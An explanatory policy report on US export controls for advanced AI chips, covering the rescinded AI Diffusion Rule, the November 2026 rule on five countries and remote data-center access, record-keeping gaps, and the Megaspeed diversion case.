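With the November 2026 rule, BIS also formally ended its only attempt to keep a nearly global account of controlled AI chips. It had published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and companies were due to start complying on May 15. On May 13, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, and confirmed that it had never enforced it.

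"Diffusion" referred to the spread of AI technology to other countries. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced AI models, but its counting system applied to chips and the computers containing them.

### A license requirement for every country

Before 2025, a seller needed a license for the most powerful chips only if they were going to certain countries or to a company with a Chinese or similar parent. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement worldwide but relaxed it for buyers BIS considered less risky. In the rule's preamble, BIS wrote that this would let officials examine any risky sale and give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses of advanced ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the existing controls didn't cover.

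The rule divided the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers:

| Where the buyer is located and headquartered | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| 18 US partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No individual license if the buyer signed a certificate |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | BIS would normally refuse a license |
| Everywhere else, including Malaysia, India and Switzerland | BIS would normally grant a license until the country's allocation ran out, then refuse |

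Each country in the last group had a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS could double it if the country's government gave assurances that it would protect the chips.

### Half-yearly reports from data center operators

A large data center operator could avoid the country allocations by becoming a "validated end user", a company that BIS had examined in advance. A company headquartered in the United States or a partner country could apply for universal status, which let it build in most of the world under one authorization. A company from any other country not under embargo could apply for national status, which required a separate authorization for each country where it built.

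A national operator could have up to 633 million TPP in a country in early 2025, equal to about 40,000 H100s, rising to 5.064 billion, or about 320,000 H100s, in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep each national operator about a year behind the computing power that BIS expected the most advanced models to need. A universal operator could put no more than 7 percent of its total computing power in any one country outside the United States and its partners, and no more than 25 percent in all such countries together. An American universal operator also had to keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States.

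BIS could enforce a percentage only if it knew the total, so operators had to report their holdings. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required an operator to account for its chips by facility every February 1 and August 1, including the types and quantities it had bought, moved, installed, lost, resold or found to be broken. The operator also had to report its inventory and the dates the goods arrived by January 15 and July 15. National operators had to add a list of their current customers.

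Companies that supplied the operators from abroad had to report the quantity, value and recipient of the goods on the same January and July dates. BIS could have compared the suppliers' figures with the operators' inventories to find missing chips.

Foundry reports and customs declarations describe individual transactions, while the rule's reports would have shown BIS every six months which chips an operator still had, including chips in American data centers that never appear in export records. The rule also required universal operators to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

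The reports did not require serial numbers. Read literally, one passage required operators to list installed chips only for data centers in the United States and partner countries, which would have left out Malaysia, where BIS had more reason to worry about diversion. This was probably a drafting mistake, since another line required the operator's total computing power everywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries.

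### Certificates for smaller buyers

A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s, without an individual license, unless it or its parent company was in Macau or an embargoed country. The buyer had to certify that it hadn't already reached the limit, and had to tell BIS when it did. The seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days after shipping. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 3.2 million TPP or more, which is 26 servers with eight H100s each.

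The 20 servers going from Fremont to Johor in the earlier example have a combined TPP of about 2.5 million. Under this exception, BIS would have received no advance notice, only a certificate up to a month after the servers left. The standard certificate had to name the buyer, which the exception defined as the ultimate parent company that owned the goods. It also had to describe the goods in general terms, but it didn't have to include the quantity or the delivery address.

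The certificate's wording also had a flaw. A company that had already received 1,600 H100s could truthfully certify that it was below the limit and then order 1,600 more, even though the second order would have broken the rule. BIS had said in the preamble that buyers must also certify that the new order would not take them over the limit, but it left this out of the standard wording.

BIS could have found some of these shipments in customs data. The bulletin *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* announced a separate AES code for them, though only shipments leaving the United States would have had it.

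Buyers in partner countries signed a certificate once, promising among other things not to resell the chips outside the group without permission. The seller sent the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a total of at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A French company with 10,000 H100s would not have appeared in these records. One with 20,000 would have appeared by name, but BIS would not have received an updated total when it bought more.

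### When Malaysia's allocation would run out

Malaysia's allocation would have covered about 49,900 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900

More powerful chips would have used up Malaysia's allocation faster. The B300 has a TPP of at least 36,000, so Malaysia could have imported at most about 21,900 B300s.

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and three data center companies without validated status had applied for licenses one after another:

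| Applicant | H100s | TPP | Running total if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20,000 | 316,640,000 | 316,640,000 |
| Company B | 25,000 | 395,800,000 | 712,440,000 |
| Company C | 6,000 | 94,992,000 | 807,432,000 |

The seller had to state the combined TPP on each application and attach a purchase order or similar contract. BIS would have added the TPP to Malaysia's total when it granted the license. Approving Company B's order would have left room for only 4,898 more H100s, too few for Company C's order. The regulatory text did not specify whether BIS would refuse that order or approve part of it.

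BIS would have known from its own decisions when the allocation was full, without waiting for customs filings. The method would have worked equally well for chips shipped from California or Taiwan. Exporters could also have followed the totals on a "Country Allocation Dashboard", which appeared on BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* and was last updated on February 10, 2025.

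### How the total could go wrong

BIS defined a country's allocation as the computing power it could have installed, but tracked use of the allocation by adding up the computing power it had licensed. If Company B had canceled 10,000 of its 25,000 chips, Malaysia's total would still have included about 158 million TPP for chips that never arrived. The license would normally have expired after a year, but the rule set out no procedure for returning the unused TPP to the allocation. Approvals can far exceed deliveries, as later happened with the H200 licenses for China.

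BIS could have counted resold chips twice. If Company A sold 5,000 of its H100s to another Malaysian company, that sale would also have needed a license. BIS would have added another 79 million TPP, a tenth of the national allocation, although Malaysia had received no new chips.

To account for this, BIS wrote in the preamble that chips would stop counting after resale, relocation, loss or failure. For a licensed resale, it could have subtracted the original entry. But only validated operators had to report such changes regularly, so BIS might not have heard about Company A's other losses. The adjustment could also have rewarded diversion. If someone smuggled 5,000 chips to China and the Malaysian buyer reported them as lost, Malaysia would have regained room to import 5,000 more.

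BIS confirmed in a press release that purchases under the small-order exception did not count toward the national allocation. If ten buyers had each received the maximum for three years, together they would have had 807 million TPP, more than the entire allocation. Subsidiaries of the same parent shared one limit, but a smuggler could have set up ten companies that appeared unrelated.

Chips that belonged to validated operators or had arrived before 2025 did not count either. In 2027, a single national operator could have had more than six times Malaysia's allocation. The dashboard figure would therefore have measured how much of one quota BIS had used, which could be far below the computing power in Malaysia.

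### The arguments over the rule

The best argument for the rule was that it would have given BIS comparable records on most of the world's large AI data centers. Validated operators would have reported the type, quantity and location of their chips, with regular updates, and some information about customers.

The system was weaker elsewhere. BIS would have had to combine license totals, operators' inventories and small-order certificates itself, and the resulting count would still have missed large numbers of chips in partner countries. Anthropic, an American AI company, endorsed the controls in April 2025 but recommended lowering the limit for small orders because of the risk of smuggling.

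When BIS abandoned the rule, it adopted much of the industry's criticism. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the bureau said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. The burden would have depended greatly on the buyer. A locally owned company in Germany would have had to sign one certificate. A national operator in Malaysia would have had to meet US government cybersecurity standards, pay for an annual outside assessment, remove certain Chinese equipment from its supply chain and either keep guards on patrol or install an intrusion alarm.

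Most of this burden came from the security conditions, not from counting chips. An operator with 20,000 H100s already needs an inventory for its insurers and accountants, so sending it to BIS twice a year would have added little work. BIS could have kept the reporting requirement and relaxed the others.

The complaint about unequal treatment was harder to answer. The partner list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 member states, including Poland and Portugal, and the European Commission publicly objected the day the US government announced the rule. According to Kharon, BIS itself later said the rule had damaged diplomatic relations by downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

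Giving every country in the middle group the same allocation was also crude. The law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out in *The Parting Blow* that India and the Solomon Islands would have had the same limit, and predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS. India has well over a thousand times as many people as the Solomon Islands. BIS could have required reports from both countries without giving them equal caps, or any caps.

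Companies building data centers in the middle group of countries had a direct financial interest in the rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* described lobbying by companies with projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India, where the rule limited computing capacity and how the companies could use it.

Operators also had reason to worry about confidentiality. National operators had to give BIS their customer lists but universal operators did not, so a Malaysian cloud company would have had to disclose names that an American competitor in the same city could withhold. To limit what became public, BIS would have published only national totals and let operators list a corporate address instead of the data center's. But a congressional committee can release export records, as one did with the H200 applications.

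### Eighteen months of an unenforced rule

After May 2025, the worldwide license requirement remained in the printed regulations for 18 months, although BIS had told its staff not to enforce it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release announcing the decision not to enforce the requirement was itself legally a rule. Federal agencies must submit new rules to Congress.

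BIS could no longer expect regular inventories from operators in the middle group. It also lost the chance to review large sales to countries such as Malaysia, where a locally owned data center could again buy H100s without a license.

The November 2026 rule kept one of the 2025 license exceptions, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster. This exception lets private companies receive controlled chips for development, production or storage. The 2025 version required companies to track how many chips entered and left each facility and update the records at least every six months. Those records can help an investigator find out how many chips went missing from a server factory, but the companies keep them and don't have to send them to BIS regularly.

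### Did Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licenses?

When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new worldwide license requirement, it also cast doubt on an older restriction, the headquarters rule, which it had introduced in November 2023 in section 744.23 of the EAR. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the part of the headquarters rule covering the most powerful chips to section 742.6 and merged it into the new requirement.

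In July 2025, the regulations were clearer about weaker chips than about stronger ones. A company supplying a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia could still find the headquarters rule for the weaker chips, those in paragraph "b" of 3A090, in section 744.23. But the license requirement for an H100 was now in a paragraph that BIS appeared to have suspended.

BIS answered the question on May 31, 2026. In its guidance, the bureau explained that the headquarters rule predated the AI Diffusion Rule and had stayed in force throughout, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). The decision not to enforce the worldwide requirement applied only to buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. A bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023".

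Trump administration officials disagreed over whether a gap had ever existed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times put the possible gap at 18 months, but only a little over a year had passed between the announcement and the guidance.

BIS has the better legal argument. It had said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers predated the rule. But the confusion was understandable, because BIS had moved the old requirement into the same paragraph as the new one and took a year to explain the difference.

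Until further notice, the guidance allowed legitimate data center operators to keep using, storing and servicing chips they already had. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) advised companies that might have broken the rule to consider reporting themselves. BIS could learn from such disclosures about sales missing from its other records.

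### Why shipping records don't show the owner

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that exporters could not rely only on a buyer's location to decide whether they needed a license. The same problem makes it hard for the government to find violations in shipping data.

Suppose the data center operator in Johor belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands, whose parent is in Shenzhen. A customs declaration for the operator's servers would list the Johor company and its Malaysian address. Adding serial numbers would identify the servers but not their owner. A search of Malaysian company records might reveal only the Singapore shareholder. An official would then have to trace ownership through two more jurisdictions.

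Ownership can also change after delivery. If the company in Shenzhen bought the Singapore holding company six months later, the servers would stay in the same racks and nobody would file a customs declaration.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS could have asked about ownership whenever a large sale to Malaysia needed a license. Without the rule, BIS depended on the seller to discover that a buyer had a Chinese parent and apply for a license. Wise and colleagues recommended that exporters trace their customers' ultimate owners, but a seller in Taiwan that did this badly, or decided that the headquarters rule no longer applied, would have sent BIS nothing. Export records therefore cannot show how many chips Chinese-owned companies bought in Malaysia in the year before the guidance.

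## The November 2026 rule on five countries and overseas data centers

Since November 19, 2026, a seller has needed a license to supply AI chips to most buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If the buyer is American-owned, the seller can file a report instead. The rule, which BIS published that day, also requires a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows that Chinese companies will use a large amount of the center's computing power. BIS can therefore expect records of many sales it could previously have missed, but it still depends on sellers and data center operators to recognize when they have to apply for a license or file a report.

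### Licenses for five countries

The new country licenses cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A Taiwanese company that ships 20 servers directly to a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor needs a license, even though it files no US customs declaration. A Malaysian reseller that sells the same servers to another company in Malaysia needs one too. BIS decides the applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

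BIS chose these countries because it considers their risk of diversion "higher-than-normal". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. That power could matter because a smuggler can avoid the rule in Malaysia by setting up a company in the Philippines, where a locally owned buyer still doesn't need a license.

The government released the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster notes that shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old terms if they meet certain conditions.

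BIS will now be able to build a list of approved buyers in the five countries. The list won't include locally owned companies that bought chips before November 19 without needing a license. If inspectors find 5,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center in 2027, BIS may have records for only the 1,000 bought most recently.

### The report for American-owned buyers

The country license isn't required if the shipper meets the reporting requirements and the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. This exemption could cover a large share of the chips, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have announced multibillion-dollar data center investments in Malaysia.

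According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the report, so the company supplying the chips reports, not the American company buying them. If a Taiwanese manufacturer ships servers from Taiwan to a Microsoft data center in Johor, the manufacturer files the report.

BIS's summary refers only to "certain reporting requirements", and neither it nor Morrison Foerster's overview lists the report's fields or deadline. A company that wants to use the exemption has to look up both in the amended EAR and can't assume they match those of an older report.

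How much BIS learns could depend heavily on which fields it requires. If it uses those in the half-yearly Wassenaar reports, a report on 20 servers for an American-owned data center in Johor will show only that 20 computers went to Malaysia. The fields in the post-shipment computer reports would give BIS a location to inspect.

To qualify, the seller has to establish at least that the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. But EconoTimes and Morrison Foerster both describe the exemption as covering an American "ultimate consignee *or* end user". Read literally, that includes an American-owned distributor in Singapore that buys the 20 servers for stock and has no customer for them yet.

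If the distributor later sells the chips to a Singaporean company, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs its own license. This improves on the customs declaration, which the exporter doesn't have to update after a resale. But BIS will learn of the resale only if the distributor applies for the license or BIS asks the distributor to account for its stock.

The separate control on data centers also applies to American-owned companies. An American cloud company in Johor can receive chips without a country license but may still need permission to rent a large number of them to a company from Beijing.

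### How much computing power a Chinese company can rent

Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the rule narrows this position considerably but does not completely reverse it. BIS still controls the chips rather than the rental contract, but the license now depends partly on who will rent the chips.

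The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license if two things are true when a company ships or transfers the chips:

- The company knows that they will go into a data center that provides computing power to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
- The computing power provided to those companies exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP.

The control covers the high-performance chips in 3A090, the computers containing them, the related ".z" goods, and associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090. Sellers also can't use the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, which normally exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled US content, so a covered chip remains under the control even after a foreign company builds it into a server.

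The threshold equals about 760 of the faster H100s, but fewer of the more powerful chips:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP | Servers with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (faster version) or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 575 | 72 |
| Nvidia B300 | At least 36,000 | No more than 334 | 42 or fewer |

BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips to train or run advanced models. The threshold is quite strict for training. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a realistic rate for a well-run project, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, so the threshold restricts that less.

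TPP measures how fast the chips can work, not how much work they do. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold and gets about 6.1 million chip-hours, while one that rents 1,000 for a week exceeds the threshold but gets only 168,000. BIS might reasonably prefer a limit on speed because the operator can apply it when signing the contract, without predicting the customer's total use.

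BIS's explanation of the rule also leaves unclear whether an operator must add together its Chinese customers' computing power. The summary refers to computing power for "companies", but the background section refers to "an entity". If two unrelated companies from Shanghai each rent 400 H100s, the operator needs to know whether to compare 400 or 800 with the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises industry to comment on the threshold and on how to add up computing power.

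### Linked data centers

An operator has to add up the computing power in "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It therefore can't avoid the control simply by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings.

Suppose a cloud company gives a customer from Shenzhen access to 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million, and the control applies. If they run separately, neither site reaches the threshold.

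A chip supplier in Taiwan can't tell from a purchase order whether two sites are linked, because that depends on how the operator has set up its network and software. The operator could also change the setup after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. This would make the total easier to calculate, but could also keep it below the threshold.

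The test is weaker still if the customer splits its rentals among operators. A company in Shenzhen could rent 700 H100s from each of five competing operators, 3,500 in all. Each operator would see only a contract below the limit, so none would have a reason to tell BIS. The company would find it hard to train one large model across five unconnected sites, but it could easily run copies of a finished model at each.

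### When a data center takes a Chinese customer later

The control also applies to changes of use after delivery. For example, suppose a Norwegian-owned data center in Oslo buys 2,000 H100s in December 2026 for local customers. The seller knows of no Chinese users and needs no license. In June 2027, the data center agrees to rent 800 of the chips to a company with a parent in Shenzhen.

The chips stay in the same racks, but the change in their end use can count as an in-country transfer. According to BIS, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then get a license, even if that company took no part in the original export. If the operator applies, BIS will learn about a change that shipping records could not show.

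Data centers that served Chinese companies on this scale before November 19 must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Otherwise they could "face future export restrictions", which might stop them from buying more chips. Operators must have received the license by the deadline, so one that applies in February may be too late.

These applications could be the rule's most informative result. BIS would learn which data centers have been renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies, including those where it had no record of the original sale of the chips. An operator that hopes to buy new chips every year or two has a strong reason to apply.

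An operator also has a reason to hesitate, because applying tells the government about its past business with Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of such arrangements. The operator could reply that it had relied on BIS's earlier advice about renting out computing power. It may want a lawyer's opinion on its past rentals before it describes them to BIS, and it has only three months to get one.

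### The exemption for recommender systems

Operators don't need a data center license to provide computing power for "commercial recommender systems". These systems select, for example, the products an online store shows a shopper or the videos in a social media feed. BIS considers them much less of a threat to national security than advanced AI models.

EconoTimes reports that the Chinese company must use the computing power only for recommender systems, and that the exemption depends on meeting reporting requirements. So BIS should receive some information about these arrangements too. As with American-owned buyers, the usefulness of that information will depend on the details of the report.

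Checking a claim of exclusive use is difficult. Recommender systems and chatbots run on the same chips, and some recent recommender systems use a similar design to the models behind chatbots. A company could run its video feed on 2,000 H100s during the day and train a language model on them at night. To notice this, the operator would have to examine the customer's software, but rental contracts often forbid that and encryption can prevent it.

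Morrison Foerster also asks how the exemption fits with the 90-day deadline. An operator whose Chinese customer uses its chips for both purposes would have to apply for a license, persuade the customer to stop one of those uses, or end the service.

### What BIS receives from each kind of sale

The table below compares several sales of the same H100 servers. In each case, BIS would also get a customs declaration if the servers were shipped from the United States.

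| Sale or change of use | What the rule requires | What BIS can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned data center in Johor | License application | The planned buyer, quantity and use, before shipment |
| American-owned data center in Johor | Report by the shipper | That someone used the exemption, plus whatever the report asks for |
| Norwegian-owned data center in Oslo with no known Chinese customers | Nothing | Nothing |
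| The same data center, if the seller knows it will rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company | License application | The data center, the customer and the planned use |
| The same data center, if it takes on the Chinese company six months later | License application by the operator or another responsible party | The change of use, if that party applies |
| Data center serving a Chinese company's recommender system only | Report | That someone used the exemption, plus whatever the report asks for |

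As with the H200 licenses, the customers named in an application can soon change. Unless BIS makes regular updates a condition of the license, it will learn about new customers only if they trigger another license requirement.

### Does a test of "knowledge" produce information?

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A seller therefore can't escape the data-center control by refusing to open an email from the customer. But BIS has no direct way to find out what the seller knows.

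If BIS receives no application for the data center in Oslo, the seller may have investigated and found no large Chinese customers. It may also have asked a few careless questions, or discovered a Chinese customer and ignored the law. BIS therefore can't treat a lack of applications as evidence that Chinese companies aren't renting chips in Norway.

The rule requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including direct or indirect ownership or control by parties in D:5 countries and Macau, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). This investigation can reveal more than the license test requires. For instance, a Chinese investor with 30 percent of a cloud company's shares is an indirect owner of its subsidiaries, but not necessarily their ultimate parent.

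The results of these investigations normally stay in the company's files. BIS could learn more from them by requiring sellers to file a negative report, declaring that they checked a large data center's customers and found none that required a license. Foundries already do something similar when they send BIS a vetting form with mostly "no" answers. The declarations could be wrong, but BIS would at least know which data centers had bought chips and who had vouched for them. It could also use a false declaration as evidence against a seller that lied.

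In the five countries, BIS depends less on sellers' knowledge of remote users. A locally owned data center needs a country license anyway, so BIS can ask who its customers are before approving the chips. BIS already requires checks on remote users as a condition of case-by-case licenses for chips going to China.

The knowledge test helps investigators after a violation, because emails showing that the seller knew about a customer from Shenzhen can support a prosecution. But investigators first need a reason to ask for the emails.

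### Measuring a customer's use from outside

Officials will have trouble checking an operator's figures from outside the building. Satellite photographs can show roughly how large a data center is and how much cooling equipment it has, and utility records can show its total power use, but neither shows who is using the servers.

The power involved is also small compared with what a large site uses. A server with eight H100s draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so 95 servers need about 1 megawatt, plus cooling. That is around 1 percent of the power in a data center that uses 100 megawatts. If a Chinese customer replaced a local one, the electricity bill might not change at all.

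Internet traffic isn't much more informative. When a company trains a model, most of the data travels between chips inside the data center, and the connection to the customer is usually encrypted. A company in Beijing can also connect through an office in Singapore. An observer could see that the data center was busy without learning how many chips each customer was using.

The operator has better records. Its scheduling software assigns chips to customers, and its invoices show how many chip-hours each customer bought. An auditor could compare these records with the number of chips in the building. If 2,000 H100s were running and the invoices accounted for only 1,200, the operator would have to explain the other 800.

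Even then, the name on the invoice may belong to a middleman. The control covers indirect access, so an operator can't ignore a Singaporean reseller that rents 800 chips and passes them on to a Chinese company. The auditor would also need the reseller's contracts and perhaps its bank records. US officials generally can't demand these in another country unless its government helps or the companies agreed to provide them as a condition of a license.

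### Malaysia's permits

The governments of importing countries have some of the information that BIS lacks. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, EconoTimes reported. The permits cover the reexports that US customs declarations miss. In November 2026, the Malaysian trade ministry was checking whether the company Speedmatrix had lawfully reexported chips it had brought into Malaysia.

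The permit records don't cover chips that arrive and stay. In December 2026 Malaysia asked Washington to name the firms importing Nvidia chips. Malaysian customs should already have import declarations with the importers' names, but would have trouble telling AI servers from ordinary ones.

BIS may not have a full list to give them either. Before November 19, a Malaysian-owned data center could buy servers from Taiwan without a US license or customs declaration. Nvidia and the server makers are more likely to know who these buyers were, at least for the first sale.

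The two governments' records would be more useful together. For a given period, officials could calculate:

chips that should still be in Malaysia = chips delivered − chips that left with a permit

If 10,000 chips arrived and 1,500 left with permits, inspectors should find 8,500. If they find only 7,900, they have 600 to trace. Some might be broken or in storage, and others might have gone to China. Neither government can do this check reliably with only its own records.

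CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Malaysia's government has told data centers they must comply with the American rules. That could help US officials get access to a site, but it doesn't commit Malaysia to sharing customs records.

### Singapore's response

Singapore has been more cautious in public. Two ministries said they were studying the rule and consulting companies and US authorities about its effects (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). They are also looking for ways to give Singaporean companies and legitimate foreign businesses "trusted access" to advanced chips.

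*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes the Singapore government as saying that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The statement sets out policy and does not commit the government to handing over records. Singapore's export controls largely follow lists that groups of countries have agreed on, but the United States created the AI chip classifications alone. A shipment that needs a BIS license therefore might not need a special permit from Singapore.

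Singapore's company and invoice records could be as useful as its shipping records. Customers use Singapore to centralize purchases of chips that go elsewhere, so a Singaporean company may have paid for servers that went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. That company's accounts could help investigators connect the buyer, the data center and the owner.

### What sharing US reports would require

The Commerce Department would need to establish its authority to share each kind of record before BIS could send Malaysia or Singapore a copy of its database. Exporters may not give their official customs filings to a foreign government unless the Secretary of Commerce authorizes it, and US law also protects license records. The department would probably want a written agreement on who could see the information and what they could use it for.

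Companies would have good reason to care about the terms, because a license application can contain prices, customer names and construction plans. A Malaysian official trying to find 160 chips wouldn't need to know what the operator paid, so BIS could share a shorter record with the buyer's name, site, chip model, quantity and delivery date.

Both sides would also need a way to match their records. Company names can be spelled several ways, and tariff codes don't identify AI servers. Company registration numbers would help match the companies, and serial numbers would help match the machines, if BIS collects them. Without these numbers, an official might mistake one shipment of 20 servers for another.

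BIS has given importing countries a reason to cooperate. It wrote that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and might respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also restrict individual foreign companies. A government could reasonably answer that it can't be blamed for failing to find the chips unless Washington gives it names and addresses.

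### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The government's main argument is that a ban on sales does little if a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a nearby country. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule brings protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. BIS also warned that advanced models could help foreign militaries and intelligence services develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step.

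This argument is strong for remote access. A Chinese company can train the same model on 2,000 H100s in Johor as in Shenzhen, but the older rules treated the two locations very differently.

*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) pointed out that the government gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion to support its choice of countries. The government also didn't show how much more new licenses could achieve than better enforcement of the existing rules. An honest Malaysian company now has to wait for a license, while a smuggler may not apply for one. The licenses can still help against smugglers who buy from honest sellers, because those sellers have to submit the buyer's name to BIS first.

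Companies in the region worry that the rule will hurt their business. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA, and analysts there warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the measures could "snuff out" the region's data center boom. That seems unlikely if BIS approves most locally owned data centers quickly, but a long queue of applications could push customers toward American-owned operators, whose suppliers only have to file a report.

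Operators with both American suppliers and Chinese customers have a harder choice. EconoTimes reported that Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expects it to become "progressively harder" for Southeast Asian companies to work with both the American and Chinese technology industries. China has threatened countermeasures but has not specified them, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

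How the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. Johnson (2026) explained in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the government issued it without first giving notice and inviting comments. Companies could comment only once the rule was in force. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work on the rule and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. BIS staff will still have to process the applications and explain to operators when two data centers count as linked.

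Bureaucracy Times also asked how the government would measure success. Counting licenses would measure the paperwork the rule had produced, not how many chips had stayed where they were supposed to be. BIS could get a better measure by inspecting a random sample of data centers in the five countries each year and publishing the share of chips it found. It would need the host governments' cooperation and, for American-owned sites, a report detailed enough for inspectors to find them.

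## Megaspeed and other diversion cases

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in data centers in Malaysia and other countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), published on December 8, alleges that three men sent servers containing Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The case is a good test of the reporting rules because the Commerce Department was suspicious of Megaspeed by 2024, and companies and governments in several countries had records of its purchases.

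### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in about two years, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). At $30,000 to $45,000 per chip, that would be 107,000 to 160,000 chips.

A better-documented delivery came in November 2025, when Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia, worth about $787 million, or $44,900 each. Bloomberg found the import in Malaysian trade records, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. If each GB300 is counted as one B300, the chips have a combined TPP of at least 632 million, which is 80 percent of the three-year allocation the AI Diffusion Rule would have given Malaysia.

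The chips arrived five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. Nvidia says the ban is still in place and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send only parts and replacement components. It's unclear from the published details who sold the GB300s. A server maker might have filled an older order, or another company might have bought them without telling Nvidia who they were for.

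The import record also doesn't show whether the sale was legal, because the seller then needed a license only if Megaspeed had a Chinese or similar parent company. Megaspeed separated from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023. BIS later listed "7Road International" as another name for two Megaspeed companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

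### Three separate inquiries

In a joint statement with the Justice Department, quoted in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), the Commerce Department says "proactive monitoring" led it to Megaspeed. The quoted passage doesn't identify the data the department monitored, which could have come from customs declarations, a tip or commercial trade records.

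According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, the country's police and customs service started an investigation without a request from any other country (*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). They suspected companies had made false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore on the way to Malaysia.

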